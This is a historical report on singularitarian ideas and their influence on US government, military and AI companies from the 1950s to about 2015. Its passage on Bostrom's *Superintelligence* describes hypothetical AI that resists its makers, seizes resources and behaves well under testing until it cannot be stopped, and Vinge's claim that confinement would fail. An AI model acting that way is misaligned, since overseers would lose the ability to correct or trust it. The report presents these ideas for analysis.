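# Singularitarian thought and its influence on technology companies, the military and government

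## What singularitarians believe and what would count as influence

Singularitarianism is the belief that technology will produce minds more intelligent than any human one, perhaps suddenly, and that what people do beforehand can determine the outcome. The arguments for it come from a small number of essays that mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers published from the 1960s onward. A self-described movement formed around them in about 2000. Its ideas, or at least its words, have since appeared in the charters of AI companies, in military writing in the United States and China, and in government policy. It is fairly easy to establish that these institutions encountered the ideas, but much harder to establish whether they acted on them, and the answer depends on what exactly the ideas are.

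Singularitarian thought centers on the technological singularity, a hypothetical point after which technological change, usually driven by machines smarter than people, is too fast or too strange to foresee. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity goes to infinity, and some writers mean the comparison literally. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished a loose sense of the term (rapid change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity), and a moderate sense that he considered the core. The moderate sense refers to an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good.

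### Three arguments for a singularity

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in a few short steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
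4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The fourth step is the intelligence explosion. The process behind it is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it early. So the founding text gives a reason to hurry, but its proviso that the machine be docile gives a reason to worry. Later readers have relied on one or the other.

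Chalmers reconstructed the argument to find its weakest point. He defined AI+ as a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, as one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. In ordinary use, superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Getting from AI+ to AI++ takes a chain of machines, each significantly more intelligent than its designer. The chain holds only if an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this the proportionality thesis and saw several ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence levels off about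 21% above where it began.

Another objection is that "intelligence" may not name a single measurable thing. Chalmers answered that the argument needs only an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming skill, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as scientific reasoning. He also allowed for what he called defeaters: a disaster, a loss of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop. Governments and companies would be the ones to make that decision.

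Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, thought such a decision would fail. His argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, relied on three mechanisms. The first was acceleration. Computer hardware had improved along a steady curve for decades, and on that basis he expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. The second was Good's runaway, though Vinge allowed more ways for it to start. The superhuman mind might be a computer, a large network together with its users, a person closely joined to a machine, or a biologically improved human. The third was competition, which Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, identify as the new element in his argument. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against building such machines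 "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge also thought competition would undermine safety. Rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would leave it less able than an unrestricted one, and rivals would prefer the unrestricted one. Nor would physical confinement work against a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards. He thought people could still influence the starting conditions, which he compared to the small push that sets off an avalanche, but he admitted that they might not know which push was right. He acknowledged that computer performance would level off and the runaway would never start if the brain's hardware were far more powerful than most researchers supposed, or if people could not automate the growing complexity of chip design.

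Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who later worked at Google, based his argument almost entirely on acceleration. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the observation that people use the tools of one period to build the tools of the next, so progress feeds on itself. Kurzweil argues that people also put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which increases the rate of exponential growth itself. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but he claims that another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and the overall trend continues. In a series of 49 calculators and computers, he found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. From such trends he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress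 at the 2001 rate.

Kurzweil's computing series is real data, but the case for extending it to technology as a whole, or to the history of life, is much weaker, because the result depends on which events one counts as major changes. The forecaster Theodore Modis also objects that Kurzweil has mistaken the steep middle of an S-shaped curve for an exponential. The two are hard to tell apart until the S-shaped curve begins to flatten.

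People often conflate these three arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to organise singularitarians into a movement, complained about this in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He wrote that the three support one another in modest form but conflict in strong form. Kurzweil's smooth curves are supposed to let people predict when developments will happen, even after machines overtake people. Vinge held that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do. If Good was right, progress after that point runs at the speed of machines, so a curve fitted to human engineering no longer applies. Kurzweil insisted that growth stays finite, with no mathematical break, and that people can say meaningful things about life afterwards because they will have merged with their technology.

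These differences matter when tracing influence because each version supports different actions. A reader of Good would focus on who builds the first machine and whether they can control it. A reader of Kurzweil could use his timetable to plan investments. A reader of Vinge would have a reason to expect that bans will fail and rivals will not wait, and a general or chief executive can use that argument without caring much about the rest of Vinge's ideas.

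### Why the form of the feedback matters

All three writers assume that progress feeds on itself. How strongly it does so makes an enormous difference, and a simple model shows why. Let *I* stand for the capability of the best AI systems, starting at 1, and let it grow each year according to

dI/dt = 0.5 × I^p

The exponent *p* measures how much present capability adds to the speed of further progress. With p = 0.5, the solution is I = (1 + t/4)², which grows quadratically. With p = 1, it is I = e^(t/2), which grows exponentially. With p = 2, it is I = 1/(1 − t/2), which grows without bound as t approaches two years.

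| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 12.25 | 148 | – |

The quadratic and exponential cases differ by about 5% after one year, which no real measure of AI capability could detect with confidence. The difference grows to a factor of twelve after ten years.

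Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the amount they do in a year is proportional to their capability. The exponent p then depends on how fast the problems get harder. For p = 2, every doubling of capability must take the same amount of research work. Because the researchers improve, each doubling then takes half as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, and the total never exceeds two years. Yudkowsky gave an early version of this reasoning in 1996, for computers that design faster computers, and Chalmers calls it the speed explosion. For p = 1, each doubling must take twice as much work as the last, so every doubling takes the same time. For p = 0.5, each doubling must take about 2.8 times as much work as the last, so capability keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls.

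Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the p = 2 case can only describe growth before it reaches some limit. Chalmers accepted this, but replied that the limits of physics probably lie very far above human ability. Kurzweil's version, exponential growth whose rate also increases, falls between p = 1 and p = 2. It is faster than any ordinary exponential but never becomes infinite.

Two complications lower the exponent. First, research needs chips, electricity and time for experiments as well as thought, and if these do not grow along with capability, they hold research back. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, a chip-technology loop and a chip-production loop. AI would probably automate software research first, and that loop also has the shortest delays. Chip production would come last because someone has to build the factories. An explosion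 might therefore run on software alone or have to wait for the slower loops. Second, ideas may be getting harder to find. Economists whom Fisher and Severini cite estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years. That estimate is based on human researchers, and it does not show whether a very large and growing supply of artificial ones would make up for the decline.

Human engineers working at a steady pace also produce an exponential curve if each doubling takes about the same effort, so such a curve is not evidence that the loop is running.

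### Who counts as a singularitarian

Mark Plus, a member of an early group of technological optimists called the Extropians, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) reserved the word for people who think that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to that end. He called "act" the "key word" and rated degrees of action by percentage. Helping when the occasion arises counted for 25%, looking for occasions 50%, and planning and creating them 80%.

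Yudkowsky added the conditions that the singularity had to be a natural event that people bring about with technology, with no mysticism in the engineering, and that it had to be for everyone. Someone who hoped to upload their own mind first and leave the rest of humanity behind might well cause a singularity, but he would not call that person a singularitarian.

Writers soon began to use the word more broadly. *Singularitarianism* (steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, 2013), an entry in the wiki of the web forum LessWrong, records that some had gone back to using it for anyone who predicts a singularity. Kurzweil, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, applied it to anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. The activist sense is the most useful for tracing decisions, combined with the concern for safety that became central to the movement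 soon after 2000. In this report, a singularitarian is someone who expects a singularity and believes that people should act now to bring it about safely.

Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion and believe they have a duty to act on that expectation, which sets them apart from several groups with whom they overlap. A person may expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, without holding either belief. Definitions of AGI vary, which has practical consequences once the term enters contracts and laws. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the biological limits of body and mind. Most early singularitarians were also transhumanists, but a transhumanist can pursue longer life through medicine without any interest in thinking machines.

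Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It became a large funder of work on AI risk after comparing that cause with others such as malaria and factory farming, and many of its members would be glad if superintelligence came late or never. Supporters of effective accelerationism, which has been prominent since 2023, instead want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose precautionary rules. They share singularitarians' excitement about acceleration but reject most efforts to steer it. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group these movements under the label TESCREAL, which covers seven linked ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI. The label is useful for showing shared ancestry but less useful for explaining a particular decision, on which an effective altruist and an accelerationist may well take opposite sides.

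The word fell out of favour, partly because Kurzweil's talk of cosmic destiny struck many people as religious, but much of the argument stayed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based the timelines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* on surveys of experts and kept his distance from Vinge and Kurzweil, but the book's core is still Good's intelligence explosion and the problem of controlling it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2021 of a "Moore's Law for everything". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, also avoided the label but, as Fisher and Severini note, presented exponential growth as practically unstoppable. Some people kept the name, including one who wrote Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* and prints "singularitarian" on his business card. Altman returned to the older vocabulary in June 2025 with an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*.

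A search for the word would therefore miss much of any influence, but a search for the argument would also count people who were not influenced, because an engineer can infer exponential growth from chip data without having read Vinge.

### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that the idea influenced an institution comes in four grades, from weak to strong.

The weakest form of influence is contact, which means that a decision-maker met the idea or the people who promote it. For example, NASA sponsored the symposium where Vinge presented his paper, but that by itself is not evidence of what anyone at NASA did afterward.

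Borrowed vocabulary is slightly stronger evidence of influence. Chinese military writers use the phrase "battlefield singularity" for the point at which combat moves too fast for human decision, but a writer can use it without expecting superintelligence. Words can also change greatly in meaning. Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has been the US executive branch's official word for AI of any kind, so its appearance in an American document no longer shows much about the author's beliefs.

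There is a stated reason when the decision-maker cites the expectation of AGI or superintelligence as a reason for the decision. For example, a chief executive might tell shareholders that a data centre is worth its price because superintelligence is a few years away. This is much better evidence of influence, but people choose reasons to suit their audience, and a chief executive who is raising money has a motive to sound certain.

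The strongest grade of influence is a changed decision, one that would probably have been different without the belief. For example, a board might turn down a lucrative contract because it expected AGI, while comparable companies were signing such contracts. Nobody can observe what the decision-maker would have done without the belief, so this finding always relies on inference. Private documents from before the decision can support the inference, as can a sacrifice that the decision-maker had no other good reason to make.

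Profit, rivalry between states and evidence from the technology could also explain what looks like the effect of belief at every grade of influence. A company may build larger models because customers pay for them. Rivalry leads governments to fund any technology that an adversary might master first, as they did with rockets and nuclear weapons long before anyone called himself a singularitarian. An official who watches AI systems improve year after year may come to expect AGI for that reason alone.

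These explanations are difficult to separate from belief, partly because of Vinge's third mechanism. He predicted that people would race to build superhuman machines for the advantage each step gives them, whatever they thought about the singularity. One would therefore expect a race among companies or armies whether decision-makers had accepted his argument or never heard of it.

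## Early contact with government and the military, 1958 to 2009

Weapons scientists, codebreakers, generals and members of Congress heard about the singularity long before any company set out to build AGI. In those fifty years, the contacts had one clear effect on policy, a clause in a 2003 law on nanotechnology. Other contacts each led to a talk, a publication or a lease, and no budget, programme or doctrine of the period appears to have been based on them.

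### Scientists in government service

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam introduced the word "singularity" in this sense in print in 1958, in a tribute to the late John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them. Both men had worked on nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, and von Neumann had also advised the Air Force on long-range missiles and sat on the Atomic Energy Commission, so the idea started close to government and the military. But Ulam did not mention machines more intelligent than people, and von Neumann's official advice was urgent because of the Soviet Union.

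Good had a similar career. He broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, spent about a decade at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and in the early 1960s worked at an American institute that did mathematical research for the National Security Agency. His paper on the ultraintelligent machine grew out of talks he gave while he was there. The agencies wanted his skill in statistics, and nothing suggests that they planned for an intelligence explosion. If there was any influence, their work probably influenced Good, who had watched wartime machines do in hours what people could not do in weeks.

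Vinge brought the argument to a government audience in March 1993, at a symposium called VISION-21 that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held near Cleveland. NASA printed his paper in the proceedings. The organisers had asked for speculation, but Vinge also offered some practical projects, mostly ways for people and computers to work as teams, such as letting mixed teams enter chess tournaments. Mixed chess teams appeared later in the decade through the chess champion Garry Kasparov, not through NASA.

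### A billion dollars for AI without a singularity

A large military AI programme is not necessarily a sign of singularitarian belief, as the Strategic Computing programme illustrates. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched it in October 1983, planned to spend $600 million in the first five years, and had spent about $1 billion by the time the programme wound down in 1993. The agency wanted machines that could see, understand speech, reason and plan, and it chose one demonstration for each service: a vehicle that drove itself for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles around an aircraft carrier.

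These goals were extremely ambitious for the computers of 1983, but DARPA had conventional reasons for setting them. Officers faced more information than they could handle, the Soviet Union had larger forces, and Japan had just announced its "Fifth Generation" computer project. The planners did not expect the machines to improve themselves or to surpass their commanders. Ambitious goals and a large budget are therefore poor evidence of singularitarian belief, in the 1980s or later.

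### From a nanotechnology hearing to a clause in the law

In the 2000s, the idea reached the federal government mainly through nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a 2002 report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. Its editors, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, both worked at the foundation, and Roco was also a leading figure in the federal nanotechnology programme. The contributors imagined direct links between brains and machines, longer healthy lives and enhanced soldiers. Their main subject was improving humans, which is closer to transhumanism than to an intelligence explosion. Roco and Bainbridge argued that the government should make research in these fields a priority, but federal nanotechnology spending was already rising for economic reasons.

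The House Committee on Science invited Kurzweil to testify on 9 April 2003. The committee was considering a bill to make the nanotechnology programme permanent, and it wanted to discuss public fears. Three years earlier, the computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. According to the transcript, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), Kurzweil told members that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s and that computers would then exceed the capacity of the human brain. He opposed Joy's suggestion to give up whole fields of research because it would drive the work underground. He considered existing safety rules sufficient for the near term and wanted faster work on defences against engineered viruses. He also suggested following the example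 of the Human Genome Project, which had spent 3 to 5% of its budgets on ethical, legal and social questions.

The most singularitarian remarks came from Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, who called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" and compared the situation to the few years between Einstein's letter to Roosevelt and the atomic bomb. He cited Kurzweil's writing on machines that surpass people and asked each witness how long that would take. He told them to pick a number so distant that nobody would hold them to it, so their answers are not careful forecasts. Kurzweil said 26 years, the chemist Vicki Colvin said 45, and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology advocacy group, said 25 to 30. The political scientist Langdon Winner answered, "I hope never", and asked why public money should go towards a successor to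 the human species. Colvin added later that such possibilities were too remote to study with much accuracy and that the money should go first to studying the health effects of nanoparticles.

Three weeks later Sherman turned his question into legislation. The committee's report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (House Committee on Science, 2003), lists what happened to his proposals on 1 May:

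- The committee accepted, by voice vote, an amendment that added the "possible development of nonhuman intelligence" to the concerns that researchers had to address.
- It also accepted a study of safe nanotechnology, with the use of nanotechnology in developing AI among the topics.
- It rejected an amendment by Sherman and Chris Bell that would have reserved at least 5% of the money for research on social and ethical effects.

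On the House bill's figures, the 5% would have been about $118 million over three years, for all such effects and not just AI. Sherman argued for it by saying that nanotechnology was "every bit as explosive as nuclear technology", Semiconductor Digest reported in *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). His colleagues were willing to add the wording without guaranteeing the money.

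The words remained in the final law, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which President George W. Bush signed that December. It requires the national programme to consider the potential use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The clause was still in the act when Congress amended it in December 2022. A legislator had cited a singularitarian's forecast as a reason to act, and changed a statute that would probably not have mentioned superhuman AI without him.

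The change was small, though. Congress authorised nearly $3.7 billion over four years, according to *US Congress OKs nanotech bill* in The Scientist, and almost all the arguments for that sum concerned industry, medicine and foreign competition. The annual budget request had grown from $464 million for 2001 to $849 million for 2004 before Sherman's amendment existed. The act also ordered a one-time study of responsible development that was to cover AI. *A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's first review under the act, states that its analysis of responsible development focused on current research into environmental, health and safety effects, which was Colvin's priority rather than Sherman's.

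Sherman continued to refer to the hearing in later years. In *Engineered Intelligence* (2007), a speech he updated in 2013, he used Winner's phrase "successor species" in the subtitle and quoted Peterson on science fiction. He described recursive self-improvement without using the term, and said he had urged DARPA to build useful systems that lacked self-awareness, "or at least ambition". Nothing indicates that DARPA changed a project in response. He also said the experts at the 2003 hearing had agreed on roughly 25 years, although only two of the four had given an answer near that. In 2019 he submitted a statement with the same title to the House Science Committee.

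### Kurzweil and the Army

Kurzweil gave a keynote called "Warfighting in the 21st Century" at the Army Science Conference in Orlando on 29 November 2004. Senior Army leaders, academics and people from industry attended. According to a news story from the conference, *Kurzweil forecasts replacement of computers by 2010*, he predicted that within six years electronics in clothing and eyeglasses would replace computers and send images straight to the retina. He also expected instant translation to be common on mobile phones by the end of the decade.

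Neither prediction came true on time, although he was roughly right about the direction of both technologies. In 2010 people still worked on laptops and were buying smartphones and the first iPads, and Google did not release its Glass eyewear to developers until 2013. The forecast about translation was closer. An iPhone application that translated speech between English and Spanish came out in 2009, and Google began testing a similar feature in 2011, but few people used such tools by the date he gave.

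Kurzweil made longer-range forecasts when the science writer Philip Ball interviewed him about the keynote for *Robot wars* (2005). He predicted that machines would match human intelligence within 25 years, including in pattern recognition, where people still had the advantage. He also predicted that swarms of tiny engineered devices would be able to carry out attacks in ten years, which did not happen. In 20 years, he said, a commander would tell a swarm of weapons to "Take that hill" and leave the tactics to the machines. When Ball asked whether military leaders would allow that much autonomy, Kurzweil acknowledged their hesitancy but thought it would fade as machines improved.

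Armies bought many more unmanned weapons after 2004, but the timing does not support crediting Kurzweil's keynote for the increase. In 2000, Congress had already set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles by 2015. The United States had used armed Predator drones in Afghanistan since 2001, and Kurzweil cited their unexpected success as the reason military attitudes were changing. Keeping soldiers out of danger was reason enough to want remote weapons. Some of what Kurzweil told the Army was also already familiar, such as his warning that too few Americans were choosing careers in engineering and science.

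In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described himself as one of five members of the Army Science Advisory Group, which advised the Army on its research priorities. This was a more serious connection than a speech, because it gave him regular access to people who made decisions about research. But his role is harder to assess. He wrote that the group's briefings and recommendations were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether he argued for anything the other members would not have recommended anyway. The Army may simply have wanted a successful inventor who followed technology trends.

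### A congressional study and a campus at NASA

In March 2007, Jim Saxton, the senior Republican on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, issued a staff study called *Nanotechnology: The Future is Coming Sooner Than You Think* (Joint Economic Committee, 2007). Roco had divided the development of nanotechnology into four generations, from passive materials such as sunscreen ingredients to molecular machines between 2015 and 2020. *Nanotechnology* added a possible fifth under its own heading, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)", and cited Kurzweil's book for the assumptions behind it. In this scenario, competition would keep driving technology forward, intelligent machines would begin to make discoveries too complex for people, and technology would be able to solve most of today's problems, including scarcity and disease.

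The passage is a careless summary. An exponential curve has a constant percentage growth rate, but the passage says that the growth rate of every such curve eventually becomes almost infinite. The dates are also inconsistent. The introduction mentions futurists who expect a radical change around the middle of the century, while the heading suggests 2020.

The author also avoided endorsing the forecast, attributing it to "some observers" and continuing with the words "Whether or not one believes in the Singularity". The author then gave reasons to expect daily life to change more slowly than science. New discoveries take time to reach products, and organisations resist change. Firms, for example, had needed more than a decade to go from replacing typewriters to rearranging their supply chains around the internet.

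Christine Peterson, who had testified beside Kurzweil in 2003, welcomed the passage on the Foresight Institute's website and named Joseph V. Kennedy, a senior economist, as the apparent author. She noticed "the Republican angle" near the end, where he argued that markets guide the future at least as well as politics does, and that regulation should depend on evidence about costs and benefits. Many Republicans already accepted that advice. The study borrowed the word "singularity" for an official document, but a reader could accept its recommendations without expecting one. Saxton's party had lost control of Congress two months earlier, and the Joint Economic Committee cannot send bills to the floor in any case.

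In February 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis announced Singularity University, and about 40 students took its first summer course that year at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. The director of Ames, the retired Air Force general Pete Worden, had hosted a founding meeting in 2008 and openly supported the project. Students heard lectures on fields such as AI, biotechnology and energy, then designed ventures meant to help a billion people within ten years. The course was not mainly about the singularity, and the school was not an accredited university.

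Worden's support shows enthusiasm at a senior level, but NASA's main role was to rent space to the new school. Ames had already opened part of its site to universities and companies, and in 2008 Google had agreed to lease about 42 acres there for a new campus. The school's lease was consistent with that policy and did not require NASA to change its research. Google also became one of the school's first corporate backers. At the time, the companies around Ames had more money to spend on AI than the officials who had listened to Kurzweil in Washington and Orlando.

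## From the Singularity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI, 2000 to 2015

Singularitarians had far more effect on Silicon Valley than on Washington, despite having very little money. Their main organisation, the Singularity Institute, was a charity that still worked out of four apartments in Berkeley in 2011 and never built an important AI system. Its influence came through people: a winner of one of its prizes co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, one of its largest donors became DeepMind's first major investor, and its founder's arguments reached the people who started OpenAI.

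### The Singularity Institute and Peter Thiel

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at age 20, with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first he wanted to bring about the singularity sooner by writing a "seed AI", a program just capable enough to improve its own code, and letting it keep improving itself. He later explained that he had expected any sufficiently intelligent mind to work out for itself what was right, in which case delay would only prolong disease and death.

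Over the next few years he gave up the assumption and concluded that a mind's skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals it has. A self-improving program would pursue whatever goals its designers had given it, including mistaken ones, and might be too capable to correct by the time they noticed the mistakes. The intelligence explosion he had wanted to hasten now looked to him like a probable catastrophe, unless someone first worked out how to give such a machine safe goals. The institute moved to Silicon Valley in 2005 and made that problem its main subject.

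Yudkowsky had changed his mind about the danger but still thought superhuman AI was possible and would matter more than anything else. A reader could agree with him on those last two points and decide to build it. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and profoundly influencing Thiel's early investments in AI.

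Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the first outside investor in Facebook, gave the institute well over $1 million in all. He also helped to pay for the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that he, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky started at Stanford in 2006 and the institute ran until 2012. The speakers included Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner, and doubters such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, so speaking there is evidence only of contact. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit and its own name to Singularity University, and a month later it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

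### How DeepMind found its first investor

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in Switzerland in 2008. Its central idea, which he had developed with his supervisor Marcus Hutter, was a formal measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

The agent is π, and V is the total reward it can expect in a given environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that can reproduce the environment, so each additional bit halves the environment's weight. An agent scores well if it succeeds across a huge range of environments, especially simple ones. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. But the formula gives "more intelligent than a human" a precise meaning, which it lacked in Good's argument.

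Legg ended the thesis by discussing what a superintelligent machine would mean for the world. He thought it would have close to absolute power and that people should prepare for it, to avoid disaster and perhaps bring about great prosperity. The Singularity Institute's Canadian affiliate awarded him $10,000 for his research. Legg was therefore a singularitarian, by the definition used here, before he had a company to promote.

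Legg met Demis Hassabis at a lecture on AI safety, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer. Hassabis was a former chess prodigy and game designer who had become a neuroscientist. The two founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis believed in the Singularity less than Legg did. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography quotes the judgement that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he shared one of the crowd's assumptions, that AI would be safest if a single elite team built it without rivals. He imagined the team working in seclusion, like the physicists of the Manhattan Project.

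Legg and Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Mallaby's account, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky there, and Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel. Business Insider, citing the New York Times, reports that Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and knew that Thiel loved chess. At a party in Thiel's house, Hassabis talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although both have the same nominal value. Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

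The contact is well documented and led to Thiel's investment, but it is less clear that he invested because he expected superintelligence. Shortform (2026), summarising another interview with Mallaby, reports that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund, championed the deal when most people saw AI as a dead end. The firm looked for improbable bets because a few enormous successes pay for many failures. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped putting money into DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to the *Book review*. This fits a contrarian investor better than someone who thought DeepMind might build the most important machine in history, who would have had less reason to stop investing when others began to agree. But Thiel had also supported the institute for years with no prospect of profit, so he probably took the subject seriously.

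The motive is clearer for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute. His fund joined DeepMind's second and third investment rounds and acquired about 1% of the company. Tallinn has said that he invested partly to gain enough standing with AI developers to press them on safety. His stake was too small to have decided whether DeepMind survived.

### Google hires Kurzweil and buys DeepMind

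Google's co-founder and chief executive, Larry Page, hired Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering to work on getting computers to understand language. Kurzweil's team later contributed to the Gmail feature that suggests short replies, and in 2018 it released Talk to Books, an experimental search tool that answered questions with passages from books.

There is little evidence that Kurzweil influenced Google beyond that team. Google Brain, its deep learning group, had started in 2011. Deep learning engineers train large networks of simple computing units on examples instead of writing rules by hand. In early 2013 Google bought the start-up of Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer, after an auction in which Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind also bid. Nothing connects Kurzweil with either decision. His appointment is better evidence about Page, who was already interested in superhuman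 AI and was willing to hire the person most famous for predicting it.

Page also wanted DeepMind. Elon Musk may have helped draw Page's attention to the company by boasting of his own investment in it. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. Facebook had offered more, but according to the *Book review*, Hassabis turned it down after talking with its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who seemed to think AI was no more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis was tired of raising money and had more confidence that Google could supply the computing power he needed.

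According to TBPN Digest, the sellers made it a formal condition that Google would not use their technology for weapons and that an independent committee would oversee the deployment of AGI. Suleyman pressed hardest for the committee. The first condition has several possible explanations, since engineers with no interest in the singularity might well object to weapons work. The second makes little sense unless the sellers expected to build AGI. They could have used the same bargaining power to ask for a higher price, and Google had no commercial reason to want outsiders supervising its technology. The second condition is therefore good evidence that the expectation of AGI changed at least the terms of the contract.

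An effect on Google's later actions is harder to find. The oversight board met at SpaceX in 2015, with Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the participants. By the end of the year both men were backing OpenAI, a competitor. Mallaby writes that Hassabis felt double-crossed because the two had listened to DeepMind's plans in confidence and then used what they had heard. Mallaby also acknowledges that Hassabis has since made concessions on the military condition.

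### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had spoken at the first Singularity Summit. His book *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, developed arguments that Good and Yudkowsky had made in essays and online posts into a long academic case that was respectable enough for a chief executive to cite.

Bostrom began with the speed at which a system's intelligence grows, which he described as the effort and skill applied to improving it divided by its resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance. Good's feedback starts once the system contributes to its own design, and growth then speeds up unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom thought a transition was more likely to take days or months than decades. A transition that fast might give the leading project enough of an advantage over everyone else to decide the future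 of the world alone. He called a world with a single decision-maker at the top a singleton.

Bostrom then asked what goals such a system would have. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, the conclusion that had changed Yudkowsky's mind. But staying switched on and acquiring resources would help a system achieve a wide range of goals. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would therefore have a reason to resist its makers and to turn everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Tests might not reveal the problem in time, because a system that understood its position would behave well until nobody could stop it. Bostrom considered confining such a machine, limiting its abilities and shaping its goals, and found difficulties with each. He also warned that developers racing one another would skimp on safety, and recommended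 that they collaborate.

Much of this argument depends on the transition being fast. If many projects improve together over decades, none gains control of the world, and engineers can learn from failures that are serious but not fatal. Bostrom discussed a slower transition but considered it less likely.

For the arrival of human-level AI he relied on a survey that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller had carried out in 2012 and 2013. They defined a human-level machine as one that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and they told respondents to assume that science would continue without a major disruption. They asked in which year the chance of having such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The respondents came from four groups:

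| Group | Asked | Answered | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI and its impacts, 2012 | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
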